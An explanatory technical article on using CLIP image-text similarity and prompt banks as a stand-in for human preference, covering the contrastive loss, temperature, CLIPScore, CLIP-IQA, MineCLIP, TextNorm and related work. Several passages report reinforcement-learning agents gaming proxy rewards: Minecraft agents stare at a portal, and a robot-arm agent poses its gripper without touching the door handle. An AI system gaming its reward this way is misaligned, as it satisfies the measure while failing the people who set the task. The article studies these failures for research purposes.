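# Using CLIP Image-Text Similarity as a Stand-in for Preference: Prompt Banks, Softmax Temperature and Failure Modes

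## How CLIP compares a picture with a sentence

CLIP, short for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training, is a pair of neural networks, one for images and one for text, that measure how well a sentence fits a picture. OpenAI released it in January 2021. Researchers use CLIP to search image collections and classify photographs. Some also use it to estimate whether people will like an image, which it wasn't trained to do.

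A researcher comparing or training text-to-image generators (programs that make pictures from written descriptions) may need to know whether people would like each of many thousands of images. Asking people is the direct way to find out, but human raters are slow and expensive. CLIP is fast, and Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, scored roughly 4,000 image-caption pairs a minute with it on a single consumer graphics card. It also needs no ratings to start from. The researcher writes a description, such as "a beautiful photo", and computes how well the image fits it, whereas a preference-tuned model needs a large record of people choosing between images before it can score anything. How closely CLIP's score tracks what people would choose depends partly on how the score is computed.

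### Two encoders and a cosine

An encoder is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and their embeddings have the same length. In ViT-B/32, the version that Hessel and colleagues used, the image encoder is a Vision Transformer. It divides a 224-by-224-pixel picture into a 7-by-7 grid of patches, processes them in 12 layers and outputs 512 numbers. (The "B" stands for "base" and the 32 is the width of a patch in pixels; ViT-L/14 is a larger model with smaller patches.) The text encoder, another transformer, splits a sentence into words and word fragments and also outputs 512 numbers.

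Each embedding is a direction in a space of 512 dimensions. CLIP rescales every embedding to length one, so that only the direction counts, and then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For an image embedding v and a text embedding c:

cos(v, c) = v₁c₁ + v₂c₂ + … + v₅₁₂c₅₁₂

CLIP compares a picture with a sentence by taking the cosine similarity of their embeddings. It equals 1 when the two embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at a right angle and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The encoders exchange no information before this step, so this calculation is the only point at which CLIP relates the picture to the sentence. A researcher can therefore compute an image's embedding once and compare it with any number of sentences, each comparison taking almost no computation.

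### Training on matched captions

A picture of a lighthouse points towards the word "lighthouse" only because of training. For the paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the web. To cover a broad range of subjects, they searched for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each query.

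CLIP's developers first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption. The network learned slowly because very different texts can accompany the same picture. They then gave it the easier task of matching each picture in a batch to its caption, which was about four times as efficient as even a simplified version of word prediction. This training is called "contrastive" because it rewards the model for telling the right caption from the wrong ones.

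A batch of three pairs is enough to show how it works. The cosines below are invented, but their size is realistic.

| | "a lighthouse at dusk" | "a dog on a beach" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse picture | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Dog picture | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Soup picture | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and training should raise those three cosines relative to the other six. It does this by reducing a number called the loss. To compute the loss, CLIP first divides each cosine by a temperature τ. It then applies a softmax to each row, raising e to the power of each result and dividing by the row's total, which gives positive shares that add up to 1. With τ = 0.07, the lighthouse picture's own caption gets a share of 0.74. The loss for that row is the negative natural log of this share, about 0.31, and would be zero if the share were 1.

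CLIP does the same down the columns, where each caption has to find its picture. Write sᵢⱼ for the cosine between image i and text j in a batch of N pairs. Then:

image loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

text loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ]

total loss = (image loss + text loss) / 2

Adding the same constant to every cosine in the table does not change this loss, because the resulting factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Training therefore constrains the differences between cosines but not their overall level.

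CLIP can learn from this training which texts go with which pictures on the web, but no one rated the images. If its embedding of "a beautiful photo" lies closer to some pictures than to others, that is because people tended to put such words beside such pictures. A panel of raters may or may not pick the same ones.

### The logit scale

The numbers that go into a softmax are called logits, and the factor 1/τ by which CLIP multiplies its cosines is the logit scale. Radford and colleagues did not choose this factor by hand. They made it one more parameter for training to adjust, alongside the weights of the two encoders. They started τ at 0.07, which is a logit scale of about 14, and they capped the scale at 100, or τ = 0.01, because training became unstable without a limit. (Their list of settings gives the cap as a "maximum temperature" of 100. In the usual sense of the word it is a minimum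 temperature of 0.01.)

The scale needs to be large so that a caption with a modest lead in cosine can get most of the share, even in a large batch. Without any scaling, the lighthouse picture in the table would give its own caption a share of only 0.36, barely more than the third it would get by chance. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, not three. Suppose that a picture has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.10 with each of the 32,767 others. At the starting scale of 14, the right caption's share is about 0.0005. At a scale of 100, it is above 0.999. The optimiser can therefore lower the loss by raising the scale.

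The logit scale is thus a by-product of learning to match images with text. Radford and colleagues compare each training step to a classification problem with 32,768 classes and one example of each. A researcher who applies a scale of 100 to two sentences about beauty and ugliness uses a value learned for a different task. Training never compared the resulting shares with the proportion of people who like an image.

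Some newer models drop the softmax altogether. SigLIP, a variant of CLIP whose name stands for "sigmoid CLIP", treats every cell of the table as a separate yes-or-no question: do this picture and this text belong together? Its loss is

SigLIP loss = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ log σ( zᵢⱼ (sᵢⱼ/τ + b) )

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sign zᵢⱼ is +1 for a true pair and −1 for a false one, and b is a learned offset. Adding a fourth caption to the table shrinks every existing CLIP share in a row but leaves the existing SigLIP values unchanged, because SigLIP scores each pair separately. A SigLIP value can therefore be read on its own as an estimate that a text belongs to an image, while a CLIP share has meaning only relative to the other captions. Like a CLIP share, though, a SigLIP value measures matching rather than preference.

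### OpenCLIP and its checkpoints

OpenAI published CLIP's weights but kept the 400 million training pairs private. OpenCLIP is an open-source code base that reproduces the method on public data, and the name also refers to the models trained with it. The project remains active, and piwheels' *open-clip-torch* release page lists version 4.2.2 on 10 November 2026. The models' training sets are mostly LAION-400M, LAION-2B and DataComp-1B, which are collections of image-text pairs from the web. LAION-2B holds 2.32 billion pairs with English text.

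CLIP models are available as many different checkpoints, which are saved sets of trained weights. The table lists some of those featured in OpenCLIP's documentation, with OpenAI's ViT-L/14 for comparison. Accuracy is the share of photographs in ImageNet, a standard classification test, that the model labels correctly without having trained on ImageNet's labelled examples.

| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy |
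|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | DataComp-1B | 72.8% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 75.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's private set | 75.5% |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 78.0% |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B | 79.2% |
| ViT-G/14 | LAION-2B | 80.1% |

The same code also loads models that other groups trained, SigLIP 2 among them, as OpenCLIP's newer documentation explains.

ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to how two checkpoints will behave on other tasks. In *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022), Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues trained OpenCLIP models of several sizes and compared them with OpenAI's. Their ViT-L/14 and OpenAI's have the same architecture and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, but OpenAI's model ranked the right picture for a caption in its top five 61.1% of the time, compared with 71.1% for theirs. They suspect the training data, because they found that batch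 size did not account for the difference. The two families are also not wholly independent, because the makers of LAION-2B used OpenAI's CLIP to filter it, according to *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023). A pair that OpenAI's model scored badly was therefore less likely to reach an OpenCLIP model trained on it.

Two checkpoints will also give different cosines for the same picture and sentence, because their weights differ and the softmax loss does not fix the overall level of the cosines. A value of 0.28 may be high for one model and ordinary for another, so a score means little unless the researcher names the checkpoint, and a threshold worked out on one model does not carry over to another. Researchers should be as careful with the logit scale, because OpenCLIP's sample code multiplies the cosines by 100 whatever value the checkpoint learned.

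Hugging Face's *Model Card for CLIP ViT-B/16*, which covers a LAION-2B checkpoint, describes the model as a research output for studying image classification. Researchers added the use of CLIP models to rate pictures.

### CLIPScore

The simplest way to turn CLIP into a score is to report the cosine for one image and one text. Hessel and colleagues proposed this in 2021 as a way to grade image captions, with a small adjustment:

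CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(v, c), 0)

The maximum replaces any negative cosine with zero, and the factor of 2.5 makes the scores easier to read. *A Conformal Risk Control Framework for Granular Word Assessment and Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) notes that the score can in principle run from 0 to 2.5, but Hessel and colleagues seldom saw cosines above 0.4, so in practice their scores lie between 0 and about 1. The score compares an image with a single sentence and uses no softmax. Comparing an image with a bank of prompts adds a step, in which the cosines for all the prompts are passed through a softmax.

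There is good evidence that CLIPScore tracks whether a caption correctly describes an image. Experts graded the captions in one set of 5,664 image-caption pairs from 1 (unrelated to the image) to 4 (no errors). CLIPScore, which needs no human-written captions for comparison, had a rank correlation of 0.512 with these grades. SPICE, an established measure that compares a caption with several human-written ones, reached 0.449. The experts graded only whether the caption was correct, so a dull, badly lit photograph of a lighthouse with the caption "a lighthouse" deserves a 4.

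Later authors have changed the scaling, which causes some confusion. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (Hu, Leung and Farnia, 2025) multiplies the cosine by 100 and still calls the result CLIPScore, so a cosine of 0.36 becomes 36 there but 0.90 on the original scale. Other papers print figures that look like plain cosines. All of these scales put images in the same order.

### Why the cosines lie so close together

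A cosine can take any value from −1 to 1. Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative cosine between an image and a caption, and nearly all of their values fell between roughly 0 and 0.4. A cosine of 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so even the vectors for a picture and its own caption point in quite different directions.

The reason lies in the way the embeddings spread out. Images cluster in one region of the space and texts in another, and the separation between the two clusters is known as the modality gap. To see its effect, write each image embedding as the average image embedding m plus a remainder p, and each text embedding as the average text embedding n plus a remainder q. Then:

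cos(v, c) = m·n + m·q + p·n + p·q

The term m·n is the same for every image and sentence, so it sets the baseline around which all the cosines vary. The term m·q depends only on the sentence and p·n only on the image, so both can raise or lower a cosine regardless of how well the two match. Only p·q reflects what a particular picture and sentence have in common, and the other terms limit how much it can change the cosine.

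The training loss does little to close the gap. It stays the same when all cosines shift by the same amount, so it doesn't push m·n up or down. The loss can also be low without matched pairs having cosines near 1. In the example with 32,768 captions and a logit scale of 100, a lead of 0.20 was enough for a share above 0.999, and a larger lead would barely reduce the loss further.

Small differences in cosine therefore matter when using the scores. At a logit scale of 100, an option that leads another by 0.01 in cosine gets 2.7 times the softmax share, and one that leads by 0.02 gets 7.4 times the share. Published comparisons often involve gaps smaller than 0.01. In a comparison by Hu and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used open generator, led a second model by 36.10 to 35.68 on prompts that mentioned a car and trailed it by 36.37 to 37.24 on prompts that mentioned a dog. Those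 gaps are 0.004 and 0.009 in cosine, and a change of checkpoint could easily move the scores by more.

CLIP scores for the same generator can differ widely between papers. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) reports an average of 0.225 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, while Hu and colleagues' figures correspond to about 0.36. Liang and colleagues had switched off classifier-free guidance, a sampling method that pulls an image closer to its prompt, and the prompts or the CLIP model may also have differed. The difference of 0.135 is a third of the usual range, but it is not evidence that the generator got better or worse.

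### What researchers do with the score

Researchers can use CLIPScore to compare generators by running each one on the same prompts, averaging the scores and preferring the model with the highest mean. Averaging reduces some of the noise in single scores, but it also hides reversals in ranking like the one between cars and dogs. To address this, Hu and colleagues developed a method that predicts which generator will score best on each new prompt and updates its predictions after every image.

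A researcher can also use CLIP to select among images by running one generator several times on the same words, scoring every result and keeping the top one. Only the order matters here, so the scaling convention is irrelevant, but small errors matter more. If eight candidates all show a lighthouse at dusk, their cosines with that phrase may differ only slightly, and the winner may score highest because of something other than the lighthouse or the dusk. A phrase such as "a beautiful photo" at least describes a quality on which the eight might differ.

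The most demanding use of the score is to train a generator on it, so that each round of training makes high-scoring images more likely. Liang and colleagues used CLIP as the only reward and raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score from 0.225 to 0.343 in 300 rounds. That gain of 0.118 is large in a band about 0.4 wide, and far exceeds the usual differences between generators. The new images are also very different from the ones the generator made before, so a score that ranked the old images sensibly may not do so for the new ones.

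Researchers now often combine CLIPScore with other rewards. In *ReCAST*, Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) studied it alongside two preference-tuned models, PickScore and HPS v2, while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. This image generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, and their method gives each reward more weight at the steps where it is most informative. They reason that a reward for matching the prompt is useful as soon as the rough layout is visible, whereas a reward for beauty or fine detail provides little information until the image is almost finished.

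## Scoring one image against a bank of prompts

A cosine of 0.24 between a picture and "a beautiful photo" is hard to interpret by itself, so researchers can compare it with the picture's cosine with "an ugly photo". If the second cosine is 0.21, the picture is closer to "a beautiful photo" in CLIP's embedding space, and a softmax can turn the difference into a score between 0 and 1. The set of prompts is called a prompt bank. Researchers have filled such banks with opposites, rival goals and altered copies of a user's own request.

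### The bank score

Take an image with embedding v and a bank of K prompts with embeddings c₁ to c_K, and write sₖ for cos(v, cₖ). The share of prompt k is

pₖ = exp(sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

where j runs over the whole bank. If just one prompt describes what the researcher wants, the bank score is that prompt's share. If a group W of prompts does, the bank score is the sum of their shares:

bank score = Σ pₖ, over all k in W

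Here is an invented example with a logit scale of 100:

| Prompt | Cosine | Share at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| "a beautiful photo" | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| "a striking photo" | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| "an ugly photo" | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| "a boring photo" | 0.22 | 0.03 |

The image scores 0.88 if the first two prompts are the wanted ones, but 0.64 if only "a beautiful photo" is wanted, because "a striking photo" then counts against it. Near-synonyms therefore belong on the same side of the bank.

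An image that matches every prompt equally well gets a score equal to the number of wanted prompts divided by K. That is 0.5 for two wanted prompts out of four and 0.1 for one out of ten, so a score of 0.3 is poor in the first bank and good in the second.

With two prompts, one wanted and one unwanted, the formula reduces to the sigmoid function:

bank score = σ( (s₁ − s₂)/τ )

With two prompts, the score depends only on the difference between their cosines. Of the four terms in each cosine, the baseline m·n and the image-only term p·n are the same for every prompt, so they cancel in the softmax. An image that lies unusually close to all kinds of text therefore doesn't score higher for that reason. The prompt-only term m·q does not cancel, and it favors some prompts over others for every image. In a two-prompt bank, this moves all the scores up or down together without changing the order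 of the images.

### Comparing prompts and comparing images

A softmax can also run over images while the text stays fixed. For a text t and two images a and b:

P(a beats b) = exp(s(a,t)/τ) / [ exp(s(a,t)/τ) + exp(s(b,t)/τ) ]

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn the strengths of two competitors into the probability that one beats the other. PickScore and HPS v2 were trained with it on people's choices between images made from the same prompt. Training adjusted CLIP's weights so that the chosen image got a high probability of winning.

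A bank score measures which text fits a given picture, whereas the Bradley–Terry formula measures which picture fits a given text. The two can disagree, as another invented example shows:

| | "Good photo." | "Bad photo." | Bank score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.88 |
| Image B | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

Image A has the higher bank score, but if the two images compete on "Good photo." alone, B wins with a probability of 0.88. B is closer to both sentences, which helps it against A but does not help "Good photo." against "Bad photo." In a softmax over images, m·n and m·q cancel but p·n remains, so a picture's closeness to text in general counts in its favour. Training on human choices can correct for this where it misleads, but a CLIP model without that training has no such correction.

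A bank score also differs from a Bradley–Terry probability in that it is calculated for a single image and stays the same whatever other images the researcher has. A Bradley–Terry probability compares two images and, when the model is trained on human choices, estimates how often people would pick one over the other. A bank score of 0.8 does not mean that people would pick the image 80% of the time.

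### Antonym pairs

The smallest useful bank is an antonym pair. Wang, Chan and Loy (2022), in *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images*, used one to grade photographs without training on any ratings. They first tried a single prompt, but the cosine between each photograph and a phrase such as "Good photo" correlated poorly with people's average ratings on both datasets they tried. They blame the ambiguity of language. "A rich image" may be full of detail or may show wealthy people, and "a clean image" may be free of noise or may show someone cleaning. A second possible reason is that a single cosine still contains the term p·n, which the cancellation described above removes.

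Their remedy was to add the opposite prompt and apply a softmax to the two cosines:

score = exp(s₁) / [ exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) ]

Here s₁ is the image's cosine similarity with "Good photo." and s₂ is its cosine similarity with "Bad photo." Using opposite prompts reduces the effect of unrelated content. For example, a photograph of someone cleaning may match both "clean photo" and "noisy photo" for reasons unrelated to noise. These partly cancel in the difference, which therefore measures noise better than either cosine alone. The formula as printed has no temperature, so if s₁ exceeds s₂ by 0.02, the score is only 0.505. With a single pair of prompts, scaling up the cosines spreads out the scores but does not change the ranking of the photographs.

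Wang and colleagues made a second important change by removing CLIP's positional embedding, a learned set of numbers that encodes where each part of the picture lies. The embedding fixes CLIP's input size, so a large photograph normally has to be shrunk or cropped, which can hide blur and noise or add distortions. Removing it let them use photographs of any size. They call the resulting method CLIP-IQA, for "image quality assessment". It uses a version of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet-50, a convolutional network that depends less on the positional embedding than a transformer does.

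On KonIQ-10k, a set of about 10,000 photographs with human ratings, the antonym pair with the standard input reached a rank correlation of 0.383. (A rank correlation is 1 when two orderings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.) Without the positional embedding, the correlation was 0.695. Stretching the embedding to fit larger pictures instead gave 0.682, so most of the improvement seems to come from keeping the photograph at its own size. With the ViT-B/32 checkpoint, however, removing the embedding lowered the correlation from 0.416 to 0.391.

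The table gives rank correlations with human ratings on KonIQ-10k, LIVE-itW (photographs with realistic camera faults) and SPAQ (smartphone photographs).

| Method | Type | KonIQ-10k | LIVE-itW | SPAQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIQE | Hand-crafted features | 0.551 | 0.463 | 0.703 |
| BRISQUE | Hand-crafted features | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.484 |
| CLIP-IQA | CLIP with an antonym pair | 0.695 | 0.612 | 0.738 |
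| CLIP-IQA+ | CLIP with learned prompts | 0.895 | 0.805 | 0.864 |
| MUSIQ | Network trained on ratings | 0.924 | 0.793 | 0.873 |

CLIP-IQA did about as well as the best hand-crafted measure on KonIQ-10k and better on the other two sets, but it trailed the trained network on all three. Much of the gap came from the prompts. For CLIP-IQA+, Wang and colleagues froze both encoders and used the KonIQ-10k ratings to adjust only the two prompts, starting from "Good photo." and "Bad photo." This raised the correlation on KonIQ-10k from 0.695 to 0.895, so CLIP's image embeddings evidently held far more information about quality than the original prompts captured. Other plain wordings did much worse than the original pair.

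A researcher can score other properties in the same way by changing the adjectives. Wang and colleagues altered the brightness, noise, colour and sharpness of 200 photographs by known amounts, and the scores for pairs such as "Bright photo." and "Dark photo." changed accordingly. They also used such pairs to score poor and improved versions of real photographs, including dark scenes and their well-lit counterparts, and the improved versions scored higher.

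To test more abstract properties, Wang and colleagues ran a user study with five pairs of opposites: complex and simple, natural and synthetic, happy and sad, scary and peaceful, and new and old. They made 15 pairs of images for each property, and 25 people looked at each pair and answered questions such as which image made them feel happier. CLIP-IQA agreed with people about 80% of the time on all five properties, where guessing would give 50%. That figure is rough, because with only 15 image pairs per property, each one changes the result by nearly seven percentage points. They also did not ask people which image they preferred, and a sad photograph can be better than a happy one. They tried "Beautiful photo." against "Ugly photo.", but for that pair they show sample images, with no user study.

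### Several pairs at once

A single prompt pair doesn't show why a photograph scored badly. *Interpretable Image Quality Assessment via CLIP with Multiple Antonym-Prompt Pairs* (Miyata, 2023) therefore uses three pairs, for sharpness, noise and brightness. The sharpness pair is "This is a good photo because it is sharp." and "This is a bad photo because it is blurred." The method multiplies the similarities by 100, applies a separate softmax to each pair, and averages the three scores. Its rank correlation on KonIQ-10k was 0.719, slightly higher than CLIP-IQA's 0.695.

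Averaging the scores from several small banks can give a different result from putting all the prompts into one large bank. Suppose a sharp but dark photograph has cosines of 0.26 with "sharp", 0.24 with "blurred", 0.28 with "light" and 0.30 with "dark". At a logit scale of 100, the sharpness pair gives 0.88 and the brightness pair 0.12, which average to 0.50. In a single bank of all four prompts, "sharp" and "light" together get only 0.13. The score depends almost entirely on brightness because "light" and "dark" happen to have higher cosines than the other two prompts. Averaging separate pairs weights each property equally, whether or not people care about them equally.

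Equal weights can also give misleading scores. In one of Miyata's examples, a photograph with a bright background and a dark subject got 57 out of 100 for brightness and 23 overall. Its overall score was the highest of the four photographs he shows, but people had given it the lowest rating.

### A goal among distractors

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries out actions, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. For a task such as shearing a sheep in a video game, CLIP can in principle supply the reward by measuring how well the screen matches a description of the goal. The other prompts in the bank then describe other things the agent might be doing, rather than opposites of the goal.

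Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MineDojo*, built such a reward for Minecraft, a game in which players explore, gather materials and build. They trained CLIP further on 640,000 short clips from narrated YouTube videos, each paired with what the narrator was saying. The resulting model, MineCLIP, compares the last 16 frames of the game with a sentence. For the goal "shear a sheep", the bank might also contain "milk a cow", "hunt a sheep" and "hunt a cow". If P is the share of the goal and N the number of prompts, the reward is

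reward = max(P − 1/N, 0)

With four prompts, the agent gets no reward until the goal's share passes 0.25, the value for a random guess. This small correction had a large effect, as the table shows by comparing it with using P itself as the reward. Both columns use the same model.

| Task | Success with max(P − 1/N, 0) | Success with P |
|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 64.5% | 8.6% |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5% | 0.0% |
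| Shear a sheep | 12.1% | 0.8% |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1% | 0.1% |

These are averages over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. For milking a cow, the standard deviation was 37 points. Fan and colleagues cut the reward off at zero because they distrusted shares below chance. The cutoff probably also helps because an agent rewarded with P itself would earn something at every step, even while doing nothing useful.

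The reward also failed for some agents whose goal was to find a fixed object, such as a portal. They learned to stand still and stare at it. The portal filled the view, which kept the share of "find a nether portal" high, and walking through it would have added little. Fan and colleagues solved this by rewarding the change in P from one step to the next, so an agent had to keep improving the match.

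On eight tasks where the game can confirm success, agents trained with MineCLIP did about as well overall as agents trained with hand-written rewards. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.40), although with eight tasks and such variable runs, the test could have missed a large one. For shearing sheep, the success rate was 52.3% with the hand-written reward and 12.1% with MineCLIP. The MineCLIP agents also received a bonus whenever they completed one of these tasks, so their results don't reflect the CLIP reward alone.

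OpenAI's original CLIP, used in the same way without the extra training, led to no successes on any of the eight tasks. Fan and colleagues suspect this is because Minecraft's blocky animals look too different from real ones. The original model also classified finished attempts unreliably. For each of four open-ended tasks, people collected 100 successful and 100 failed attempts. MineCLIP's classifications matched the human labels with F1 scores of 97 or more out of 100. F1 combines the share of claimed successes that are real with the share of real successes found. The original CLIP scored 98 for finding an ocean but only 49 for finding a portal.

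Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, took CLIP models at Google DeepMind and used them without further training on the environment. The probability that the agent has reached a goal is the goal's softmax share among a set of possible goals, with a temperature τ. They then applied a threshold β:

reward = 1 if p > β, and 0 otherwise

The distractors are a random sample of other tasks possible in the same environment. Baumli and colleagues drew the sample once and kept it throughout training, because a new sample at every step would have given the same screen different rewards at different times. An episode ends when the reward is 1 or the time runs out. The agents never received the true reward during training.

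The experiments used two environments. In Playhouse, a simulated home, the agent had to find an object, lift it or put it next to another one. In AndroidEnv, an emulated Android phone, it had to open a named app, first from a set of ten common apps and then from a set with fifty more. As training raised the CLIP reward, the true reward on new goals rose too. A gap remained between the two because CLIP sometimes gave a reward when the agent had not reached the goal. Increasing the model size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made success detection more accurate and produced better agents. More descriptive wording of the goals also helped.

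Baumli and colleagues looked for reward hacking, in which the proxy keeps rising while the true reward falls, and saw none within their training budget. However, their design makes hacking harder than it would be for an image generator. The agent gains nothing from raising p above β, and it can only reach screens that the environment can show. A generator trained directly on a bank score can change any pixel and is rewarded for every increase in that score.

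### A user's prompt against altered versions

The banks so far had the same prompts for every image. When a user asks a generator for "a photo of two dogs", the bank can instead hold that request along with versions of it that would be wrong, such as "a photo of three dogs" and "a photo of three cats". Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, call this method TextNorm. For a reward r, a request x₀, an image y and altered requests x₁ to xₘ, the score is

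score = exp(r(x₀,y)/τ) / [ exp(r(x₀,y)/τ) + Σᵢ exp(r(xᵢ,y)/τ) ]

The score drops if an altered request fits the image nearly as well as the real one, because the model can't clearly match the image to one of them. For simple requests, a rule can produce the alterations, for example by changing the number of objects. For others, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write the alterations, guided by examples of common image-generator mistakes.

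The table below lists published CLIP cosine similarities between two sample images and several versions of the request "a deer and an orange". The last two columns show the softmax of these cosines at a logit scale of 100.

| Prompt | Cosine, image 1 | Cosine, image 2 | Share, image 1 | Share, image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a deer and an orange" | 0.385 | 0.301 | 0.82 | 0.07 |
| "a deer" | 0.314 | 0.314 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
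| "a deer and two oranges" | 0.368 | 0.295 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| "a deer-like orange" | 0.344 | 0.304 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| "an orange-like deer" | 0.348 | 0.321 | 0.02 | 0.53 |

The bank shows that "an orange-like deer" describes the second image better than the prompt that scored 0.301. A researcher who saw only that score might accept the image, because 0.301 is a fairly high cosine for CLIP.

For their main results, Kim and colleagues used two preference-tuned models, ImageReward and PickScore, as r instead of plain CLIP. They applied the softmax to each model's scores and averaged the two results, in some cases with a penalty when they disagreed. To test the resulting scores, they generated 50 images for each of 550 requests and had three people mark each image as good or bad, mainly according to whether it matched the request. The table shows the probability that a good image scores above a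 bad one made from the same request, so 0.5 is chance.

| Score | Mixed requests | Counting objects | Two different objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

TextNorm led on all three sets, and its advantage was largest for counting, where the altered requests target the usual mistake. The comparison slightly favors TextNorm because Kim and colleagues tuned its temperature and penalty on the same benchmark. A further test separated the effect of the bank from that of combining two models. PickScore alone averaged 0.764 over all requests. Adding a bank of altered requests raised this to 0.780, and adding the second model raised it to 0.822, so most of the gain came from combining the models.

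A bank of random prompts lowered PickScore's average to 0.641. The reason becomes clearer if the formula is rearranged. TextNorm puts images in the order of

r(x₀,y) − τ log Σᵢ exp(r(xᵢ,y)/τ)

The second term is roughly the reward of the best-fitting alteration. When the alterations describe likely mistakes, subtracting it penalises images that contain those mistakes. When they are unrelated sentences, the term varies from image to image for reasons unrelated to the request, so subtracting it adds noise.

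Kim and colleagues also trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on TextNorm and asked people to compare its images with those of models trained on ImageReward or PickScore. When the models were trained mildly, on the best-scoring samples, people preferred the TextNorm model for matching the request about twice as often as they preferred the others, and image quality was about the same. With reinforcement learning, which optimizes the score more strongly, the match improved further but the images looked worse. The researchers suspect this is because the people who labelled the benchmark had mostly judged the match. A bank of altered requests contains nothing about beauty, so training on it doesn't reward the generator for preserving beauty.

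### Contrast without a prompt softmax

A second prompt can also help without a softmax. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated humanoid robot with CLIP. Their basic reward is the plain cosine between the rendered scene and a goal such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". The refined version, which they call goal-baseline regularisation, adds a neutral description of the scene, "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal, the baseline and the scene, all of length one, and let L be the straight line through b and g. Then:

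reward = 1 − ½ ‖ α·proj_L(s) + (1 − α)·s − g ‖²

Here proj_L(s) is the point on the line nearest to s, and α sets how far the scene's embedding moves towards that point. At α = 0 the formula gives the plain cosine. At α = 1 the score depends only on the scene's position between "a humanoid robot" and "a humanoid robot kneeling", so details such as the colour of the floor should matter less.

At α = 1, the projection is closely related to a two-prompt bank. A scene's position along the line depends on the difference between its cosines with the goal and with the baseline, which the sigmoid formula also uses. The two methods rank scenes in the same order as long as no scene lies beyond the goal on the line. Their rewards differ in size, and the projection needs α instead of a temperature. Rocamonde and colleagues found that most intermediate values of α worked better than 0 or 1. In a test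 with a car climbing a hill, the projection made the reward rise more smoothly towards the top, provided the scene had realistic textures.

Their main results use the plain cosine. The robot learned five of eight poses, including kneeling and doing the splits, with a 100% success rate as judged by one of the researchers. It managed "hands on hips" 64% of the time and never learned to cross its arms or stand on one leg. Success depended heavily on how the scene looked and on the checkpoint. Kneeling succeeded 36% of the time with the simulator's original colours and 91% with more realistic ones. Of the four CLIP models tested, the robot learned to kneel only with the largest, OpenCLIP's ViT-bigG/14.

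A plain cosine reward can also be misleading when an agent acts correctly. *FuRL* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) plotted a CLIP-style cosine reward while an expert controller moved a robot arm to press a button, and the reward did not rise steadily as the arm approached. In another task, an agent learning to open a door with the help of such a reward moved its gripper to where it would be after the door had opened, without ever touching the handle. It got stuck there, in a scene that looked partly like success.

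Contrastive CLIP rewards are still in use in 2026, although not always with a bank of prompts. Xiang, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *S²COPE*, trained a model to describe images and used OpenCLIP's ViT-H/14 to score the descriptions. The reward for each description is the logarithm of the original image's share in a softmax over a batch of 1,300 images. This is the second kind of softmax, in which the text is fixed and the images compete. A description such as "a photo of an animal" gets a low reward because it fits many of the other images. When Xiang and colleagues removed the other images from the reward, the descriptions became generic.

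After ten rounds of training, classifiers that used the descriptions beat the best of four earlier methods by an average of 7.4 percentage points across eight datasets. Ten volunteers found the new descriptions more informative than the untrained model's in 96% of comparisons. Xiang and colleagues trained their model on pairs of descriptions, one with a higher reward than the other. Training on the pairs with the largest differences in reward gave an accuracy of 83.5%, compared with 76.9% for the pairs with the smallest differences. They conclude that small differences in CLIP's reward are mostly noise, which is relevant to any use of CLIP scores.

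### Why a bank score might track preference

None of these methods was trained to predict which image people would choose from a bank of sentences about beauty. The case for using a bank score in that way rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Fit: the cosine between an image and a text rises as the text describes the image better.
2. Wording: the prompts state what people want from an image.
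3. Scale: the number does not hang on arbitrary settings, such as the temperature or the count of distractors.
4. Robustness: the order in which the score puts images survives when someone optimises images to raise it.

If all four hold, people will tend to prefer an image with a higher bank score, even when the image was generated to score highly.

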